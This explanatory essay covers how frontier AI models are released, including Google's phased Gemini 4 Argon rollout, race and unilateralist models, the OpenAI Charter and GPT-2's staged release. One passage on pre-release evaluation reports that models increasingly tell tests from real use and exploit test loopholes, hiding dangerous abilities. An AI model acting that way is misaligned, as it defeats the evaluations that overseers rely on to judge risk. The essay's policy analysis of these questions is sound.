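# Can AI safety advocates and fast-moving developers agree on how capable AI systems are released?

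## What a release decision is, and what each side wants from it

A release decision determines who outside a company may use an AI model it has built, in what form and from what date. The disputed decisions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers are the companies and groups that build these models. Safety advocates are researchers, campaigners and officials who want stronger checks before a capable model is released. The two sides overlap, since some safety advocates work for developers. Since 2019 they have tried several ways of deciding together, including company boards, published safety rules, government testing and law.

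Google's release of its Gemini 4 Argon model in autumn 2026 is a fairly typical recent case. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it on 30 September, the journalist Duncan Riley reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026). Outside the company, only the about 650 vetted organisations in Google's Fairwind Program could use it, including the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. These organisations and Google's own teams had a version without the guardrails against cyberattacks. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access and promised to gather testers' feedback before releasing the model more widely, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google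 restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

Thirteen days later, Google opened Argon to paying subscribers of its Gemini app and to programmers who pay to build with the model. The version without cyber guardrails stayed inside Fairwind, as Riley noted in *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers* (2026). Within two weeks, Google's management had set different terms for three kinds of user of the same model.

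### The range of options

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) places such choices on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman, who works at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that more open releases make outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control. The levels also differ in how far a developer can reverse a release.

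Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, comes before any form of release. Management can switch the model off at any time, but the code and research the model has produced remain. Before the September announcement, Argon's agents had rewritten 32,000 lines of a video decoder that Google publishes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because companies that use their best systems to speed up AI research are deciding out of public view which models will reach the public and when.

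In a restricted release, only selected and vetted users get the model. The developer can cut off a user who breaks the rules, but it cannot recover what that user has already learned or built, and it may never find out who else had access. Solaiman pointed out that users can share screens and passwords, and that those who hold a copy of the model can send the file to someone else. Solaiman still thought restricting access was worthwhile because it slows sharing.

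Staged release doesn't fit neatly on Solaiman's scale, because it is a schedule in which each step is one of the other options. The developer widens access a step at a time and watches for harm in between, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It can stop or go back a step as long as no one else has a copy of the model. In 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to publish the model itself later. Somebody leaked the model 12 days into the hosted stage, and the company could no longer control access to it in stages.

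With paid access through the developer's servers, customers send requests and receive answers but never hold the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do: monitor use, cap it, revoke accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model altogether. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic took two models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Withdrawal could not undo any harm users had already done, but it prevented new harm from that source.

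Open weights are the exception to all this. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it acquired in training, and anyone who downloads them can run or alter the model. The host no longer controls that copy. Its new owner can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to other software and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names five properties of downloadable models. Two are that the developer cannot rescind access or monitor use. The other three (broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run the model locally) are much of the reason people want open weights. Since nobody can revoke such a release, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) emphasises the last choices before it, which are the release channel and the documentation that goes out with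 the weights.

How open a release is does not determine how many people it reaches. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which makes a system available, from access, which also depends on money, hardware and skill. A downloadable model that needs a rack of specialised chips may reach fewer people than a closed chatbot. The web page for Google's October notice, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), was titled "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", but using the model required a subscription or a paid account.

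### Who decides, and on what evidence

The developer's management makes the release decision unless someone else intervenes. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that the organisations building these systems largely determined how to release them, and that no standards body existed to define a responsible release. Governments have occasionally intervened since then. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model, at the Trump administration's request, to customers the administration had approved.

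Decisions about internal deployment are even harder for outsiders to see. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies have become more open about external releases, but far less is known about how they decide on internal use. It is also unclear whether the law covers internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could cover use inside a company. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that a blurred line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" lets working internal systems escape the rules entirely.

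Management's main evidence about danger comes from pre-release evaluation, which tests a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or troubleshooting a biology experiment, and try to persuade it to answer requests it would normally refuse. A success shows what the model can do, at least under the test conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence because better tools, a cleverer prompt or more attempts might have produced a success.

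A clear test result about what a model can do doesn't show how it will behave. A model that can break into a network may never try to, or may try without succeeding reliably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes unmeasured risk as the behaviours and capabilities that matter where people will use the model but that evaluators haven't adequately characterised. This risk can grow while the model stays the same, for instance when a customer connects it to tools or gives it permissions that no evaluator tried. Tests can also overstate a model's danger or usefulness. For example, a model that saw the test questions in training may look more useful than it is.

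Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. They also reported that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Someone else might have waited given the same results, because the tests left the risk uncertain and management had to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable.

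### The case for releasing quickly

One response to the limits of testing is to learn from how people use a model after release. Solaiman observed that people were still discovering what generative systems could do, both helpful and harmful, and that some effects may be undetectable before deployment. A developer that holds a model back for more testing therefore also delays evidence that testing may not be able to provide.

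OpenAI has long based its release policy on this idea and on the related idea that society should adapt to AI gradually. In the February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for releasing a series of steadily more powerful systems so that the public, institutions and lawmakers could get used to each before the next arrived. He saw the alternative as a sudden jump for which nobody had prepared. He added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. OpenAI has also said it does not believe a process like the June 2026 arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol "should become the long-term default".

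The argument from gradual adaptation is good when each release is a small step and the gaps between releases are long enough for people to adapt, but neither condition is guaranteed. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only about a week before Google announced Argon.

Delay also postpones benefits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judged that the benefits of frontier systems probably outweighed their marginal risks (the risks they add to what people could already do without them), but allowed that the next generation might be different. That judgement predates Anthropic's Mythos model, whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed US officials in 2026, so it now carries less weight for cyberattacks. But the same skill also helps defenders find and repair flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* is based on the idea that hospitals,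 governments and telephone networks that get a model early can fix their systems before attackers have anything comparable.

Competition is another argument for release, because one company's restraint protects the public only until another company offers the same capability. When OpenAI tested its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. Downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have denied an attacker very little. Worse, on this view, a careful developer that waits may lose customers and influence to one that takes fewer precautions.

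The last argument concerns power. Solaiman warned that closed development leaves a few rich companies, most of them Western, in control of the technology and the field's direction. Outsiders also cannot check a system unless they can use it. Open weights help most with these problems because they allow independent audits, private use and adaptation to languages that large firms neglect.

These arguments do not all favour the same kind of release. Learning from use and gradual adaptation both work with hosted access, which lets the developer withdraw the model. The worry about concentrated power is a reason to favour open weights, since a company that hosts a model decides who may use it and on what terms. A person can therefore accept the first two arguments and still oppose publishing the weights of a frontier model.

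### The case for waiting

The main reason for caution is that a developer can release a delayed model later but cannot recall weights it has published. This reason is weaker for hosted models because a company can withdraw them, but it still cannot undo harm they have already enabled, such as a successful attack on a hospital. Delay can also cause permanent harm if the hospital could have used the model to fix the vulnerability in time. Whether release or delay does more harm depends on who gets the model first, which is why releases that give defenders access first appeal to people on both sides.

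A separate objection is that many of the people at risk never consented. If attackers misused Argon, those harmed would include bank customers and hospital patients who never agreed to Google's terms of service. The risk also crosses borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the misuse of open-weight models a matter of shared international interest, because the risks spread irreversibly once the weights are out and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Solaiman argued more broadly that the people most affected by these systems rarely work at large technology companies, and that they need the power to shape the systems or refuse them.

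Tests and safeguards also lag behind abilities, and safety advocates want time for them to catch up. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. The thirteen days between Argon's two releases may be enough to repair a safeguard that vetted users have broken, but that is too short for such research.

It is not obvious how long to wait before releasing a model. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This is equally a problem for people who demand proof of safety before a release and people who demand proof of harm before a delay. A company that postpones a release can also keep using the model internally, perhaps to build the next one, while outsiders know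 less about it than they would have after a release.

### Facts, values and trust

The same disagreements exist within individual companies. Solaiman cited a survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers thought that professionals should be responsible for later misuse of a system they had released. Any large developer is likely to employ people on both sides of that question.

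Suppose some Google employees had opposed opening Argon to subscribers in October. One might have expected attackers to get past the guardrails within days. That is a disagreement about facts, and more testing could narrow it. Another might have accepted management's estimate of the odds but thought it wrong to expose hospital patients to that risk for the sake of faster coding. Testing can't resolve that disagreement, because it is about whose interests count and by how much. A third might have accepted both the estimate and the aims but doubted that managers under commercial pressure would hold back a model if the test results were bad.

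That last disagreement is about trust, so better arguments do little to resolve it. People often treat disagreements about trust as factual ones, and then more data doesn't change anyone's mind. Doubters need to see the evidence for themselves or have some power over the outcome. Developers lack trust too. A developer may share a safety advocate's concern and still fear that outside reviewers will leak its secrets, favour a competitor or never finish.

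### Five tests of a shared release process

A shared release process is one that gives people outside the developer's management a regular say in release decisions. To work, it has to handle all three kinds of disagreement and keep competing companies participating. These two requirements lead to five tests.

1. Who has a voice? Customers and security firms can speak for some interests. People who would bear the harm without using the product need someone to speak for them too, whether a government, an independent body or their own representatives.

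2. What information do they see? A summary that the developer has written is worth much less than access to the model itself, with its guardrails off and time to probe it. Reviewers also need to know how the company already uses the model internally.

3. Can they delay or stop a release? A veto is the power to stop one. The right to advise, or to publish a critical opinion, is weaker, though it may still embarrass a company into changing its plans. In Argon's case Google offered the US government access voluntarily, and Google chose the date of the wider release.

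4. Are rivals bound too? If they are not, the careful company pays for its care and the public may gain little. Developers cannot simply arrange this among themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies which share safety information directly risk breaching antitrust law, the law against collusion between competitors, and that a government or private intermediary may have to stand between them.

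5. Is it quick and predictable enough for developers to stay in it? A company can plan around a review with a fixed limit, such as the 30 days that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set as the maximum for voluntary government vetting. An open-ended review gives it a reason to leave, or to lobby for the end of the process. Speed competes with the second test, since reviewers who must finish in a month will look at less. OpenAI went along with the June restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol while describing them as temporary and expecting broader availability within weeks.

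## Why competing developers find restraint hard: early models and pledges, 2013 to 2019

A developer that would rather be careful may still hurry if it expects its rivals to hurry. It may also release something harmful by honest mistake, after more cautious developers considered the same step and held back. Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute modeled each problem mathematically in 2013, six years before OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. In the years between, AI researchers and companies made their first public promises not to race.

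### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the level of safety the winner chose.

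A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity", or hostility, between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI works, while at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, the last variable. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little, but if it is small, a mediocre team can win by taking risks.

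In a Nash equilibrium, each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. If its enmity toward rivals is e, winning instead of losing to one is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and the extra risk ε in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ is at least en. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. When there are many teams, each would rarely have won by being careful, so it has little to lose by taking risks.

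Knowing rivals' progress also makes things worse, for a different reason. If all teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. It will consider this worthwhile whenever the leader's safety is above Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, so a leader that wants to stay ahead has to cut its safety to that level. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Teams that don't know they are nearly level can't cut their safety in response.

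The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, so only the direction of each change means much, and even that has exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams gamble, and adding teams makes it more likely that a strong one will win without gambling. With the importance of skill set at µ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, the risk can also be lower if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only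 its own.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. They also thought secrecy about capabilities could help in a hostile race, although it makes trust harder to build. This complicates release decisions, because releasing a model shows rivals how far its developer has got.

Their race has a finish line and a single winner, whereas commercial developers release one model after another. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) considered a race that never ends, in which companies compete to stay ahead. The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought the pressure to hurry would remain as long as being first brought at least a moderate advantage. They admitted that being first might not bring that advantage, because a company that enters a market later can borrow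 from the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for the rules to settle. If the benefits of entering later outweigh those of being first, a developer has much less reason to cut corners.

### Does safety always cost speed?

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, which looks too pessimistic. A reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams need their AI to be safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. For example, a coding assistant that deletes its users' files won't sell. Askell and colleagues agreed that markets can reward safety, since customers may pay less for a dangerous product and failures can lead to lawsuits and damage a developer's reputation.

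They reply that the argument holds even if safety work speeds up development, as long as the next dollar spent on safety adds less speed than the same dollar spent elsewhere. If ten engineers testing a product would catch faults that would otherwise ruin it, a company would hire them even in a fierce race. Another ten might study how criminals could use the product against strangers. Their work might save the company some time too, but less than ten more engineers training the next model would, so competition pushes the company to drop it.

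This answers the objection but narrows the conclusion. Competition mainly threatens the precautions that protect people other than the developer and its customers.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and customers penalize drug companies for their failures. They expected weaker pressure on AI companies, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm would fall on third parties. A large enough disaster could also cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

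### The unilateralist's curse

The racing teams knowingly accept danger to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group can go wrong even if every member cares only about the common good. They had first circulated the argument in a 2013 working paper. In their model, several actors can each take a step alone, and each estimates the step's value with some error. The step happens if any one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. The most optimistic estimate also tends to be too high, for the same reason that the winner of an auction often overpays.

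In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits, thinking a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. Publishing a model's weights is more like what the *Progressive* magazine did in the late 1970s, when its staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and printed it. Probably only four governments had known the secret, and each had kept it. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong to publish, but nobody could unpublish the article.

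The risk of a harmful release grows with the number of developers who could make it. Suppose that five developers could each release the same harmful model, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. Voting on releases would change those odds, but a strict voting rule can also block a beneficial release, even if each developer has a 90% chance of recognising it as beneficial.

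| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release | 41% | over 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring unanimity gives every developer a veto, so the most pessimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, citing the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members. In the table, moving from majority to unanimity stops fewer than one more harmful release in a hundred and blocks about 40 more beneficial ones in a hundred. If harmful and beneficial releases were proposed equally often, unanimity would be worth it only if a harmful release did about 47 times as much damage as a beneficial one did good. That could be true of a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but it is hard to believe of a slightly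 better coding assistant.

Majority voting works this well only because the five judgments are independent. If the developers' errors always coincided, a harmful release would go ahead 10% of the time under all three rules. If half of each developer's 10% error came from a blind spot in a test that all five use, a harmful release would still win a majority about 5% of the time, and requiring unanimity would hardly help. Adding a sixth developer that relies on the same test wouldn't help much, but using a different test could.

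The vote also fails if someone ignores it. Bostrom and colleagues imagined five nations able to cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. In the five-developer example, one such holdout raises the chance of a harmful release from 0.9% to about 10%. Bostrom and colleagues saw a case for denying the holdout a vote, partly for fairness and partly to encourage others to accept the result, but this doesn't stop the holdout from acting.

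They also doubted that only those able to act should vote, since this leaves out people who would suffer the consequences and anyone who could have developed the technology but thought it too dangerous to try. A vote among frontier developers would likewise leave out researchers who declined to build such models for safety reasons.

Actors who can't hold a vote can still protect themselves by raising their own standards for acting. Each can ask what it would believe if it turned out to be the only one in favour. In one version of the model, initiatives are worth nothing on average, and the errors in judging them are as large as the real differences between them. Two actors should then each proceed only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more. With four actors, the threshold is 1. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues also recommended sharing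 evidence and deferring to common rules. They cited as a precedent the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, in which American microbiologists stopped work until they could discuss the dangers. The next year, they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in California.

One objection is that acting alone has often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. A later essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends this view. Bostrom and colleagues answered this objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. The objection is stronger for a hosted model, which its developer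 can withdraw, than for open weights.

### When cooperation is rational

Askell and colleagues asked what would make a company choose caution for its own benefit. They considered two companies, each of which either develops AI responsibly (cooperates) or does not (defects). For either company, let a be the value of both cooperating, b the value of cooperating alone, c the value of defecting alone and d the value of both defecting. If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, then cooperating is rational when

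p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

A company is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rival more (higher p), expects larger shared gains from caution (higher a), loses less if it is the only careful one (higher b), gains less from cheating (lower c), or sees a race by both companies as worse for itself (lower d).

Suppose each company gets a = 8 if both are cautious and d = 3 if both race. If only one races, it gets c = 10 and the cautious one gets b = 0. Both prefer mutual caution to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust alone can't help. Now suppose a fine reduces c to 6. Caution becomes rational for a company that is more than 60% sure its rival will be cautious. If customers also reward the cautious company enough to raise b to 2, it only needs to be more than a third sure. If both companies also realise that an all-out race would be worth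 just 1 to each of them, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can reward or punish the other's earlier conduct. Cooperation is harder when the leaders are closely matched, since a small shortcut could change who is ahead. Askell and colleagues also warned that breaches may be hard to recognise. A company can spend too little on safety without meaning to, and its rivals may not know whether it has kept an agreement.

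Their evidence from other industries favours agreements with outside enforcement. They compared two self-regulation programmes and noted that experts generally consider the nuclear power industry's more successful than the chemical industry's. This may be because the nuclear programme inspects plants and has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful penalties.

Askell and colleagues recommended joint safety research and more openness about how companies make decisions. This is compatible with the 2013 race model, in which more information usually adds danger, because the dangerous information in that model is about capability, and companies build trust by showing what precautions they take. In practice, it can be difficult to disclose precautions without revealing capability. If a company reports that a model passed a demanding security review, rivals may also learn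 what the model can do.

Companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else, but antitrust law limits what they can agree to. After AI company leaders publicly discussed slowing down in 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

### The Asilomar principle and the OpenAI Charter

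In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the Asilomar AI Principles. According to Askell and colleagues, the principles committed their many signatories to avoiding an arms race, though such commitments were "admittedly still abstract". A shared statement can build trust by showing signatories that others have the same worry, but it doesn't change what a company gains by breaking its commitment.

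OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details of the commitment would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

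In the race model's terms, a company that kept this promise would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them, just when the race was closest. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough, shared its values and took safety seriously. The Charter also says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, so the company planned to keep competing until it judged those conditions met. The clause did not cover the release of any particular AI model before AGI.

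The promise nearly disappeared in OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The company's original proposal, in December 2024, didn't mention it. Before letting the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new for-profit company to adopt the Charter as its guiding principles. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the advocacy group Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. But it added that the clause would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it wasn't.

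Six months later, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) listed new principles for OpenAI without the promise. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could happen well before anyone is close to AGI, but he did not say what would trigger it or commit OpenAI to letting a rival finish first. Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the 2018 Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by the clause. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposed shared safety standards for AI companies while arguing that "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration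 of power.

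## GPT-2 and the search for publication norms, 2019 to 2022

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for a page or more, and let the public download only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI was worried about misuse and wanted to see whether AI researchers could agree on what to publish. Over the next three years several groups tried to write shared rules, but none of the rules could bind a developer that disagreed.

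### From February to November 2019

The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story about a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz finding their valley. OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that about half the samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, and noted blunders such as fires burning under water. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, post abuse and automate spam.

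OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest GPT-2 model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It admitted that it was not sure this was the right decision and that some researchers could reproduce the results anyway. It believed that withholding the rest would limit how many could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

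For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff about the decision. Colleagues had told one senior staff member not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. That person also wanted to take a symbolic stand, believing that if researchers didn't start changing their habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they wouldn't be ready in five years, when it mattered. Then in January 2019 a Google blog post listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar system. OpenAI expected Google to publish in the usual way, so it wanted to set the terms of the debate first.

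In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's earlier stance.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version the public could download | Share of the full model's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
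| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI initially reported that the first three versions had 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Before each release, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from the next version, whether anyone was misusing the last one, how much demand there was for good uses and how soon others would publish something similar. It released the May version partly because it thought many groups could already train a comparable model.

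### What the partner studies found

OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research groups before their public release. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. OpenAI approved each project, and the licence barred the groups from using the model for anything else.

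According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at Cornell later asked people to score each version's credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model.

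That is a sensible way to judge a single release, since anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter version. But the same reasoning could justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if nobody would have accepted the total increase in danger at the start.

The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and got usable propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use the model to produce propaganda, but not that any wanted to.

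Machine-written text looked difficult to detect. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If one post in a hundred were machine-written and a detector were right about 95% of posts of either kind, it would correctly flag 95 out of 10,000 posts and wrongly flag 495, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 correctly and 10 wrongly.

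By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no code, instructions or cases of misuse. Its report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, was cautiously optimistic, as Shevlane put it, because the feared surge of machine-written disinformation had not arrived. The report recommended using staged release and research partnerships again.

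### The objections

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had briefed journalists before the announcement, and some scientists complained that reporters got to try the model before they did. The press then simplified OpenAI's position. OpenAI had only ever said it was unsure whether the model was too dangerous to release, but in November The Next Web still ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). Shevlane pointed out that a developer can hardly avoid being suspected of seeking publicity, because to warn of a new danger it must claim to have built something new, and other researchers will hear that as a claim for credit.

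Others thought the risk was too small to justify the fuss. Noting that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points, one researcher joked on Twitter, "So it's dangerous now." The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news relative to the benefits of better writing tools. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), posted on the site of the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a case for releasing the model. It asked how much scale OpenAI was worried about, and noted that even OpenAI wasn't confident of the harm.

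The sceptics were right about GPT-2 itself, as far as anyone could tell by November. Their argument from small improvements looks weaker now. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, in 2020, and readers generally could not tell its fake news articles from real ones.

Advocates of open science objected that secrecy weakens defence. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", since researchers could not build defences against a model they couldn't study. His team trained its own fake-news generator, Grover, and adapted it to detect the articles it wrote. Shevlane asked him why releasing both the generator and the detector should make the world safer, when handing out 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would not. Zellers agreed about the guns but thought researchers should still be able to examine them.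 That is a good argument for giving researchers access, but it doesn't show that everyone else should have the model. A detector also helps only if websites pay to run it and readers care about the result.

OpenAI also had defenders. An open letter had asked the company to release the full model, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded by disputing the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

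### Who followed OpenAI and who did not

A staged release could only work if other groups able to build a similar model also waited. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several groups held back. Hugging Face said in May that it would not publish a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs had doubts but followed the same schedule out of respect for colleagues. The chip company NVIDIA trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model and published the code but not the model. In early 2020 Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter model, a decision that an OpenAI interviewee attributed to concern about generated text.

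In May, Zellers and his colleagues withheld the largest Grover model from the public but published the code for training it. They also sent the model to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers had looked up their names on Google. In September they published the model in full, reasoning that similar models were by then available.

In the best-known case, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had copied the full GPT-2 in about 200 hours and would release his version on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the model's developers spent an hour explaining their concerns to him. He took them seriously but still meant to publish. Then Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm itself.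 Shlegeris thought the important question was whether researchers would respect each other's requests for caution when someone built a truly dangerous system. Leahy decided not to publish because he didn't want to be the person who broke that norm.

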